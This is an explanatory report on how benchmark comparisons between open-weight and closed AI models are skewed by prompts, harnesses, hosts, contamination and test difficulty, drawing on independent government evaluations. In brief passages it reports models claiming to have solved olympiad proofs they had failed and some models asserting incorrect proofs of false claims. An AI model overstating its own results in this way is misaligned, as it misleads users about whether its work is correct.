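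The experiments show how a developer could inflate a score, but not that any developer did so deliberately, although the paper's subtitle refers to "strategic overclaiming". They also support DeepSeek's published AIME 2024 results for the four distilled models, which came within 2.3 points of Sun's. The team did have trouble reproducing the improvements that other groups claimed for models built on DeepSeek's.

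### Prompts and agent software

Developers often know how to get the best results from their own model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, evaluated GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. The prompt asks only for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score, in that order. The drop is larger than any gap between the five models that CAISI listed on those tests, all of which scored at least 95%.

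Such large effects may be unusual for simple question sets. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports scores from 74% to 80% for gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond under different prompts and temperatures, but the differences were not significant with 198 questions. Repeating the test with identical settings gave a similar spread.

The harness matters much more when a model works as an agent, because it also determines which tools the model has. On SWE-bench Verified, switching harnesses changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and the open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. The two models' scores ranged from about 55% to 72%, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*.

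Epoch AI considers a single standard harness good enough for comparing models, and recommends leading products such as Claude Code for measuring how much a model can do. Using these products makes direct comparisons harder, because a developer may tune the harness to the test. Both approaches are reasonable. But if a parity claim rests on tests of a closed model in a plain harness and an open one in a harness built for it, those tests neither compare the models under the same conditions nor show how much the closed model can do.

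### Open weights on other people's machines

Anyone can run an open-weight model, so many companies host them, some better than others. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reproduces a chart from Artificial Analysis, which ran gpt-oss-120b 32 times on AIME 2025 at each of 11 hosts. The median score was 93.3% at eight of them, 90.0% at Parasail, 83.3% at Google Vertex and 80.0% at Amazon. Groq and Azure had initially scored lower and then improved, although the weights had not changed.

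Epoch AI later found a fault that might explain Amazon's result. When Epoch used Amazon's service through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many hosts, the service did not receive the correct reasoning-effort setting, and gpt-oss-120b performed the same at low, medium and high effort. Amazon's 80.0% matches the score OpenAI had reported for medium effort, so Amazon may have been running the model at that setting.

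Epoch AI tested several open models and found that the choice of host was the largest source of variation in results. Some hosts returned empty or cut-off answers, and some set lower limits on answer length than they advertised. Others rejected requests because of traffic limits, which Epoch AI counted as wrong answers in this experiment, though not in its regular evaluations. New models fared worse than established ones, which is a problem because outsiders most want to test a model in the week it appears. The format in which a tester sends requests can also affect scores. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, reported a 23-point difference on a customer-service benchmark between its own interface and the standard one.

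Most of these faults lower the open model's score. A closed model is usually served by its developer or a licensed host, so it is less exposed to them. If an open model scores well below its advertised result in an outside test, the host may therefore be the cause, rather than an exaggerated claim. Testers could use the developer's own service, but those with unpublished questions often avoid it for security reasons.

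CAISI dealt with the problem by downloading GLM-5.2 and running it on its own servers. It used a compressed version that stores each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai appears to serve that version to customers. Before relying on its results, CAISI checked that it could reproduce Z.ai's published scores on GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026. This approach is probably the best safeguard available to outsiders, but it takes a lot of hardware.

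Independent reruns often produce scores similar to those developers report. Epoch AI compared self-reported GPQA scores for top models with its own runs and found no significant differences. With 198 questions, the comparison can't rule out inflation of a few points, but it would probably have detected inflation of around ten points.

### Reflection 70B

One claim did fail when outsiders ran the model. In September 2024, Matt Shumer of the start-up OthersideAI presented Reflection 70B as the world's best open-source model. The model wrote a first answer, reflected on it and then corrected any mistakes. The Decoder's *World's best open-source model falls short of promised performance* describes the model naming Venus as the planet closest to the sun, then changing its answer to Mercury. OthersideAI had checked the training data for overlap with the benchmarks and put the weights on Hugging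 Face.

Outside testers could not reproduce the scores. IBM recounted that Shumer apologised five days after his claims, writing that he "got ahead of" himself. Nearly a month later Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied the training data, published a post-mortem and the materials needed to repeat the tests. According to VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report*, Chaudhary found a bug in the initial code that had inflated several results, and he still could not reproduce all of the original figures.

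The check for overlap could not detect a fault in the evaluation code. The problem came to light because other people could run the model. Marina Danilevsky, a researcher at IBM, called their demands for the weights and attempts to repeat the results "science acting correctly".

### What a parity claim should report

Outsiders can repeat a comparison only if the developer describes it fully. Miller, Hochlehnert and colleagues, and Sun and colleagues all make recommendations, which together suggest that a parity claim should include:

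1. The exact version of each model and the date of the test. For the open model, this also means the numerical precision, hardware and serving software.
2. The copy of the benchmark, the prompt, the harness, and the settings for temperature, top-p, answer length and reasoning effort.
3. The number of problems and of attempts at each, and how the developer scored refusals, errors and cut-off answers.
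4. The difference between the models with its paired standard error, and both models' results on every problem.

Sun and colleagues add that a developer should run the rival model under the same conditions instead of copying its published score. The statistics are no obstacle, since *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations, uses methods that are decades old.

A developer should also state in advance the largest gap it would still call parity, because failing to find a difference is not evidence that the models are equal. Suppose it chooses three percentage points, and both models score exactly 80%. By Wang's rule of thumb, ruling out a larger gap would take about 680 problems with one attempt at each. Repeated attempts could halve the error, as they did on HumanEval, and reduce the number of problems needed to about 170, which is nearly six years of AIME problems.

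## Testing for memorised answers

More problems and more attempts make a score more precise, but they can't correct an error that pushes every run in the same direction. If the test questions were in a model's training data, a problem known as contamination, the model will get an inflated score on every run. Researchers look for contamination by asking a model to finish a test question from its opening words, or by testing it on questions written after its training or on altered versions of questions it may have seen.

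### Finishing a half-written question

A model that has never seen a question should rarely be able to complete it word for word. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each question in several mathematics tests and counted how often they reproduced the rest exactly. They compared Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which most distillation experiments of early 2025 started from, with Meta's Llama 3.1.

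| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Minerva Math (2022) | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

One MATH-500 problem is to find how many positive integers n > 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Given only the opening words, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question exactly, wrote out a solution and reached the right answer, 7. Llama continued with a different question, about divisors.

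Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of MATH-500 questions when given only 60% of the wording, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, which is newer than Qwen2.5, Qwen's figure was 2.0%.

Qwen's zeros on new tests show that it was not just good at guessing how mathematics questions end. But testers have to hold back enough of each question. When Wu and colleagues supplied 80% of the text, Llama exactly completed 10% of the questions in AIME 2025, an exam held after the model's release, presumably because contest problems often end in stock phrases. The Minerva Math result also shows that an old test is not necessarily contaminated.

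An exact completion is strong evidence that the question was in the training data. Failure to complete it is only weak evidence that the question was absent, because the model may have seen a paraphrase, or seen the original too few times to recite it. The completion rate also doesn't measure how many points a model gained from memorisation, since it might have solved some of the memorised problems anyway. Wu and colleagues did not test DeepSeek-R1 or o1. Their finding mainly undermines the MATH-500 scores of models built on Qwen2.5, including several that DeepSeek distilled from R1.

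### Contests held after training

MathArena, a project based at ETH Zurich, tests models on mathematics contests soon after they take place. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) also used the new contests to look for contamination in old ones. It compared each model's scores on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, using human results to estimate how much the difficulty had changed. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 exam than the comparison predicted. Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview exceeded the prediction by about 40 points. The excess was much smaller for HMMT, a less prominent contest.

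This adjustment is rough, because an exam that is harder for people may not be harder for models to the same degree, but that could hardly explain 40 points. AIME 2024 was also the main mathematics test in the first parity claims. The parity claim for R1 holds up fairly well on newer problems, since R1 trailed o1 by less than one problem on half of the 2025 exam.

Balunovic and colleagues tested later open and closed models side by side on four contests from 2025.

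| Model | Weights | AIME | HMMT | BRUMO | CMIMC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | closed | 95.0% | 88.3% | 91.7% | 90.0% | 91.3% |
| Grok 4 | closed | 90.8% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 83.1% | 90.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | open | 90.0% | 90.0% | 91.7% | 85.6% | 89.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | open | 91.7% | 90.0% | 95.8% | 75.6% | 88.3% |
| GLM 4.5 | open | 93.3% | 77.5% | 92.5% | 71.3% | 83.7% |
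| Gemini 2.5 Pro | closed | 87.5% | 82.5% | 90.0% | 58.1% | 79.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | closed | 84.2% | 67.5% | 90.8% | 66.9% | 77.3% |

The best open model was two points behind GPT-5 on average, which is within the margin of error. However, most of these models came out months after the contests, so their training data could have included the problems. MathArena marks such results on its leaderboard. Even a new contest may contain old material. MathArena's team found that problems similar to eight of the 30 in AIME 2025 were already online, though these were mostly easy.

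GLM 4.5 scored 22 points lower on CMIMC than on the better-known AIME, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a closed model, scored 29 points lower. CMIMC may simply be harder, so GLM 4.5's lower score is not clear evidence that it had memorised AIME problems.

A correct final number can come from memory or a lucky guess, so the same group also tested proofs. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave models the six problems of the 2025 US Mathematical Olympiad within hours of their release. Experts graded four attempts at each problem. R1 averaged 2.0 out of 42 points, QwQ and o1-pro 1.2 each, and o3-mini 0.9, although the models almost always claimed to have solved the problem.

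These low scores do not show that the models had memorised their AIME answers, because the olympiad is harder and requires writing proofs rather than finding a number. The results are also weak evidence about parity, because every model scored too low for the test to separate them. An updated R1 from May 2025 scored 12.6, ahead of OpenAI's o3 at 9.1, but the difference was not significant and the update was released after the problems were.

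A year later the leading models had almost solved this contest. GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 US olympiad, according to the conference abstract of *Beyond Benchmarks*, a newer paper from the MathArena team. Enterprise DNA reported earlier MathArena results of 95.2% for GPT-5.4, 74.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 47% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 44.6% for the open model Step-3.5-Flash. The open model scored close to Claude Opus 4.6 but far below the other two closed models.

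Open models did better on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, in a test by Cline, a company that makes a coding agent. *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026) reports scores of 42 out of 42 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 41 for Claude Fable 5, 35 for Kimi K3, and 30 each for DeepSeek's V4 Pro and V4 Flash, just above the gold-medal threshold of 29. Cline took each model's best score on each problem from several attempts and used other models as graders, so the totals are probably higher than a user would get from one attempt.

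MathArena has since retired its contests as too easy. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes replacements drawn from new research papers, including questions with a definite answer, false claims that a model should decline to prove, and theorems that need a computer-checked proof. GPT-6.1 Sol leads with 80.6%, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, has 54%. On the false claims published in August, GPT-6.1 Sol never claimed a proof, whereas K3.1 Pro sometimes claims incorrect ones. The best open model is therefore well behind GPT-6.1 Sol on recent research mathematics, even though Moonshot's own table put it roughly level with two other leading closed models.

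### Altering known problems

Changing a question should reveal whether a model has memorised the answer. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, the collection from which MATH-500 comes. Doctoral students with mathematical training wrote two new versions of each problem. The simple version has a different answer but can be solved by the original method. The hard version changes only a little of the wording, but the original method no longer works.

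For example, in one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are picked at random. The chance that the three sit next to each other is 1/12. In the hard version, the three also speak in a set order, and each must sit beside the next speaker. The second speaker must therefore sit in the middle, which reduces the chance to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the hard version in 10 of 20 trials. In some of the other trials, it repeated the reasoning for the original problem and answered 1/12.

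| Model | Kind | Original | Simple change | Hard change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | closed, reasoning | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | closed, reasoning | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| o1-preview | closed, reasoning | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | closed, general | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | closed, general | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | open, mathematics | 58.8% | 51.6% | 27.2% |
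| Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct | open, general | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |

The simple changes are the better test of memorised answers because they leave the difficulty about the same. They hardly affected the reasoning models. Qwen's score fell by seven points, only slightly more than GPT-4o's five and Claude's six. Qwen had evidently memorised many questions, but when the numbers changed, it could still solve most of the questions it had originally got right.

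The larger drops on the hard versions partly reflect harder mathematics. To separate this effect from memorisation, the researchers read 20 of o1-mini's errors on problems whose easier versions it had solved. They estimated that about 40% of these errors, and 25% of Claude's, came from memorised methods that no longer applied. These percentages represent only eight and five errors, but they show that closed models can also depend on familiar problems. The table has no open-weight reasoning model, so it can't show whether R1's score would have dropped more than o1-mini's.

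### When random rewards raise the score

Reinforcement learning normally rewards a model for correct answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) instead trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness. Its MATH-500 score, initially 49.4%, still rose with almost all of these rewards.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
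| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance, with even odds | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

The same rewards mostly didn't help Llama and Ai2's OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse. The gains also depended on the age of the test. On AIME 2024, the random and wrong-answer rewards each added about 10 points, compared with 15 for correct rewards. On AIME 2025, the weak and false rewards changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points, and correct rewards had a clear advantage.

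Shao and colleagues proposed that the training was amplifying a useful habit of writing Python code. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run it. Those answers were right 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the rest. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers containing code to above 90%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training, but the same opening cut the score of Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct by more than half.

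Random rewards can amplify a habit because the training algorithm, GRPO, limits how far a word's probability can move in one round, typically to 20% either way. Without this limit, the upward and downward pushes from random rewards should cancel out. But once a probability has fallen below the lower limit, further pushes down have no effect, while pushes up still do. Above the upper limit, the reverse is true. A word that already has a probability of 85% can never reach its upper limit, which would be 102%, so only the upward bias remains. Words that were already likely therefore become more likely still. When Shao and colleagues removed the limit, the consistent gains disappeared.

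Wu and colleagues accept that this bias exists but think it amplified memorised answers. To test this, they generated new arithmetic problems by computer and trained the same Qwen model on them. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, but random rewards did not. They concluded that contamination, not Qwen's mathematical strength, explained the earlier gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that false rewards switch a model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. But novelty is not the only difference between long arithmetic and contest mathematics. A model may be unsure of each step in long arithmetic, which by Wu's own account leaves the bias little to amplify. Random rewards may therefore have failed for a reason unrelated to contamination.

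Part of the gain may not have been real improvement. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argued that studies of this kind had set the starting scores too low. In a review also titled *Spurious Rewards*, Graphcore Research put the model's true starting score at 64.3%, the figure Hochlehnert and colleagues measured, instead of 49.4%. From that higher score, random rewards added about 6.5 points instead of 21.4. Wu and colleagues also found that much of the apparent improvement came from the model adapting to the prompt format.

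Later experiments weaken the idea that only Qwen responds to random rewards. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that false rewards helped Llama on two kinds of logic task, and attributes such differences to how well a model's existing abilities suit the task. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) used random rewards to train a version of OLMo-2 on strings of random words preceded by an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The model's accuracy on a held-out test rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The training contained no real questions, leaked or otherwise, so the gain must have come from something the model had already learned.

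*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, considers the explanation still open, partly because the studies used different prompts and settings. More than one explanation could also be correct. A low starting score probably accounts for much of the original gain, and the training probably amplified both useful habits and remembered answers.

Whichever explanation is right, a higher MATH-500 score for a Qwen model is poor evidence that a new training method works. Shao and colleagues retested two published methods that need few or no correct answers, and both worked on Qwen but mostly failed on other families. A gain on Qwen alone may therefore mostly reflect how Alibaba originally trained it. A developer who claims to have reproduced o1's training should show that the method works on a second family of models and on new problems, and that it clearly beats random rewards.

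### What filters miss and teachers pass on

Developers usually try to prevent contamination by searching their training data for text that overlaps with known tests. A typical filter removes any document that shares a run of, say, ten words with a test question. It catches copies but not rewordings. The question about 2²⁴ could appear as "Count the exponents above 1 for which 2²⁴ equals a whole number raised to that exponent", which would pass the filter and still teach the model the answer. A translation would do the same, as would a forum post that discusses the solution without repeating the question.

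Shortening the run to four or five words would catch more rewordings but also remove text that wasn't copied from a test, since thousands of contest problems use the same phrases. A filter also can't catch a test that the developer didn't think to include in it. Even exact copies get through, as Qwen's completions show, and Wu and colleagues call removing them from large web crawls "notoriously difficult". Sometimes the overlap is within the benchmark itself. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), Alibaba's report on Qwen2.5-Math acknowledged possible contamination because MATH's training and test problems are so similar.

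Distillation can also put test problems into a student model's training data, in ways that are harder to detect. A developer may have a teacher model write full solutions to questions from a large public collection that includes reworded test problems. A teacher that has memorised test questions may also reproduce them when asked to write new practice problems. Discarding solutions with wrong answers increases the share of remembered questions, because the teacher is especially likely to get those right. The student's developer can search the teacher's output for overlap with the test, but usually can't inspect the data that trained the teacher.

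NovaSky's claim that Sky-T1 matches o1-preview relied partly on AIME 2024, where memorised answers are hard to rule out. Sky-T1 was built on a Qwen2.5 model and trained on outputs from QwQ-32B-Preview, the model with the largest sign of contamination on that exam. This doesn't prove that Sky-T1 learned any test answers, and anyone can search its 17,000 published examples. But a comparison on a later exam would have been more convincing.

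Leaked answers can't explain all the gains from distillation. OpenThinker3, for example, also improved greatly on a contest held after its base model came out.

### Whether open models are more contaminated

Closed models learn from much the same internet, and outsiders can't inspect their training data either. Contamination biases a comparison only if it inflates one model's score more than the other's. If R1 and o1 had each gained five points on a test from leaked questions, the difference between their scores would be the same.

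Contamination can make two models look more evenly matched than they are, even when both have memorised the same answers. Two models that would solve 80% and 60% of unseen problems will score 90% and 80% on a test if both have memorised the same half of it. A true gap of 20 points then appears as 10.

The clearest recent evidence of memorised answers in closed models comes from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three models about each programming task in the benchmark, varying the prompts over 15 turns to draw out details the models should not have been able to give. Given a short hint, GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix for one bug. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a task's text and solution when given little more than its ID number.

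OpenAI also had engineers examine 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Some tests, for example, required a function name the task never mentioned. A model that solved every sound task and failed all the faulty ones would score about 84%, so a higher score could partly reflect memorised solutions. In one case, GPT-5.2's reasoning trace contained information from later release notes about a parameter that the tests required but the task did not clearly specify.

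OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder cases of contamination. It later audited SWE-bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken too.

OpenAI's findings are credible because they count against its own model, but they don't settle whether open or closed models benefit more from memorisation. The company did not report how often each model had memorised answers, and it did not test any open-weight models. Memorisation could therefore have widened or narrowed R1's small lead over o1 on SWE-bench Verified.

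The evidence from mathematics suggests that contamination varies more between individual models than between open and closed ones. Qwen2.5 and Llama both have open weights, but only Qwen2.5 had memorised much of MATH-500. Balunovic and colleagues found signs of contamination on AIME 2024 in most leading models, and the most extreme case was an open model. Dekoninck and colleagues report that models almost always score about the same on MathArena's newer research questions whether a set was published before or after the model's release. Contamination is therefore unlikely to explain much of the 27-point gap between GPT-6.1 Sol and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

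## Independent tests on unpublished tasks

When a tester writes new tasks and keeps them secret, developers can't have trained on them and can't choose the tests on which their own model does best. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, has tested several Chinese open-weight models partly on such tasks. In May 2026 it reported that one of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro, came close to the leading closed models on published exams but fell far behind on unpublished tasks.

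### DeepSeek V4 Pro

According to the scores in DeepSeek's technical report, V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old when CAISI tested V4 Pro in April. On CAISI's own benchmarks, it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The two sets of tests therefore give very different estimates of how long an open-weight model took to match closed ones.

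CAISI ran nine benchmarks, two of them unpublished.

| Benchmark | Published? | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | yes | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| FrontierScience (science) | yes | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | yes | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | yes | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | yes | 99% | 94% | 96% |
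| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | yes | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | yes | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (programming) | no | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | no | 79% | 63% | 46% |

V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the first six tests, and its average on those six was slightly higher. Independent runs of most of the published tests therefore support DeepSeek's portrayal of V4 Pro as level with Opus 4.6. On the last three tests, V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 points and GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39.

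In PortBench, which CAISI wrote itself, the model has to rewrite a working command-line program in another programming language. Its score is the share of hidden test cases that the new version passes. The ARC-AGI-2 tasks come from a set that the ARC Prize Foundation calls semi-private because a few outside parties may have seen them. CAISI averaged the results differently from the foundation, so its percentages aren't comparable with those on the official leaderboard. The 32% on CTF-Archive-Diamond is also uncertain, because CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the 285 tasks and estimated its results on the rest.

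In CAISI's tests, V4 Pro performed about as well as OpenAI's smaller and cheaper closed model, GPT-5.4 mini. The two scored 44% and 41% on PortBench, and both scored 32% on CTF-Archive-Diamond. CAISI also compared their costs on seven benchmarks, counting only tasks that both had solved. V4 Pro was cheaper on five, and its costs ranged from 53% less than GPT-5.4 mini's to 41% more. Matching GPT-5.4 mini is a respectable result for DeepSeek, but it is a much weaker claim than parity with Opus 4.6.

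### How CAISI ran the tests

CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing the results, so it could not drop the ones on which V4 Pro did well. This removes a source of bias common in developers' tables, though the initial choice of benchmarks could still have introduced bias.

CAISI ran the weights on its own servers and reproduced the developer's published score on GPQA Diamond. It later did a similar check with GLM-5.2. This is useful, but GPQA Diamond consists of single questions, so it would not reveal a fault that appeared only in long sessions with tools. PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond both depend on such sessions.

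In those tests, every model ran in the same simple agent software, a standard loop in which the model reasons, uses a tool and receives the result. Every model had the same budget of weighted tokens. According to a later CAISI report, each output token counts in full, each new input token counts for 23%, and every input token, new or repeated, adds a further 2%.

The 2% matters because an agent usually rereads the record of its session at every step. Suppose a model writes 200,000 tokens and reads 400,000 new tokens, and rereading brings its total input to 20 million. Its weighted total is 200,000 + 92,000 + 400,000 = 692,000. That is within the one million limit for PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond but over the 500,000 limit for SWE-bench Verified. A model that takes many small steps can therefore run out of budget without writing much.

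### GLM-5.2 and the limits of one benchmark

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and described its coding ability as "roughly positioned between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8". In July, CAISI judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, but level overall with GPT-5.2, which was then six months old.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
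| GPQA Diamond | 91.4% ± 2.0 | 90.9% ± 2.0 | 95.5% ± 1.5 |
| FrontierScience | 74.5% ± 3.1 | 79.5% ± 2.9 | 79.0% ± 2.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 98.6% ± 0.8 | 97.1% ± 1.2 | 100.0% ± 0.0 |
| PUMaC 2024 | 95.5% ± 1.4 | 97.3% ± 1.1 | 96.4% ± 1.3 |
| SMT 2025 | 97.8% ± 1.0 | 95.7% ± 1.3 | 98.7% ± 0.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 75.3% ± 2.0 | 87.1% ± 1.5 | 81.0% ± 1.8 |
| PortBench | 41.7% ± 4.5 | 60.7% ± 4.0 | 78.0% ± 2.6 |

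GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 score almost the same on the five exams, but Opus 4.8 leads by 19 points on PortBench. The standard error of that difference is about six points, even without pairing the two models' results, so the lead is very unlikely to be noise. GLM-5.2 also trailed by 12 points on SWE-bench Verified, which is public, so the case against Z.ai's claim does not depend on an unpublished test.

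But PortBench also separates closed models from each other. GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.8 by 17 points on PortBench, almost the margin by which Opus 4.8 beat GLM-5.2, but lost to Opus 4.8 by six points on SWE-bench Verified. Opus 4.8 scored eight points higher than Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified but hardly any higher on PortBench. Perhaps Anthropic's gains on the older benchmark came partly from familiarity with it, or perhaps OpenAI's models happen to be good at rewriting programs in another language. Either way, a large gap on PortBench is good evidence about such rewriting but weaker evidence about programming in general.

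### How difficulty changes the size of a gap

A difference in ability can look large or small depending on how hard the test is. Suppose the stronger of two models always has ten times the weaker model's odds of solving a task, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.

| Weaker model's score | Stronger model's score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.9% | 0.9 |
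| 90% | 98.9% | 8.9 |
| 50% | 90.9% | 40.9 |
| 25% | 76.9% | 51.9 |
| 1% | 9.2% | 8.2 |

The models differ equally in ability in every row, but the difference in their scores changes with the difficulty of the test. It nearly disappears on the easiest test, where both solve almost everything, and it also shrinks on a test that is too hard for both. A tester could make the gap look as wide as possible by picking tasks that the stronger model usually solves and the weaker one usually doesn't.

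Scores on the mathematics contests in this table are near the maximum. On PUMaC 2024, CAISI measured 96% for GPT-5.5, OpenAI's large model, and 93% for its small model, GPT-5.4 mini. On PortBench, the same two models scored 78% and 41%. Similar PUMaC scores therefore don't show that an open-weight model equals a closed one.

The results on published and unpublished tasks look less contradictory when the models are compared by mistakes instead of correct answers. V4 Pro lost about 10% of the marks on GPQA Diamond, while GPT-5.5 lost 4%. The two lost 56% and 22% on PortBench, and 54% and 21% on ARC-AGI-2. V4 Pro therefore lost more than twice as many marks on all three tests. The six-point gap on GPQA Diamond was an early sign of the difference that PortBench made obvious, but a weak one because six points is about a dozen questions.

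Saturation can't be the whole explanation, because FrontierScience is also far from saturated and GPT-5.5 led V4 Pro there by only five points. V4 Pro does seem closer to the leaders at answering science questions than at long programming tasks or unfamiliar puzzles.

### Cybersecurity tests in two countries

Most other government comparisons concern cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) keeps its own set of tasks. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the closed frontier. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

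The estimate draws on two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, from tasks a technically minded novice could do to tasks that need an expert. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

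In the other kind of test, a model must complete a long chain of steps in a simulated company network. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the leading models even when it was new. AISI trusts this comparison less because it has fewer networks than tasks, and because when a model stops partway, it is unclear whether it lacks the cybersecurity knowledge or the ability to carry out a long plan. AISI also thinks its set-up slightly underestimates open-weight models, since it made no special effort to get the best performance from them.

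The open-weight models were much cheaper. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4 Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

Later in July, the two governments jointly tested Kimi K3, whose launch table included no cybersecurity benchmarks. The scores below for K3 and GLM-5.2 come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The average for the leading US models on ExploitBench comes from Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

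| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Simulated network, average step reached out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 completed the whole network in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2 but clearly worse than the leaders. UK AISI and CAISI called the assessment preliminary. K3's hosting at the time limited which tests they could run, and their overall estimate of its ability has a wide margin of error because it comes only from ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks.

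Much of the 44-point gap on ExploitBench comes from which closed models K3 was compared with. In its report on GLM-5.2 earlier that month, CAISI had measured 38.1% for Opus 4.8 and 40.7% for GPT-5.5, not far above K3's 32%. Those scores are not strictly comparable with K3's, since GLM-5.2 got 21.4% in the earlier report and 24% in the joint one. But they suggest that K3 was fairly close to the closed models of that spring and far behind the newest ones. AISI had warned that its figure of four to seven months might not last, because the closed models of April 2026 had made some of the largest jumps it had seen.

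### GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

The newest open-weight models have had less thorough testing. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it reported that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, another cybersecurity benchmark, compared with 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). It also reported a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double that of the model's predecessor.

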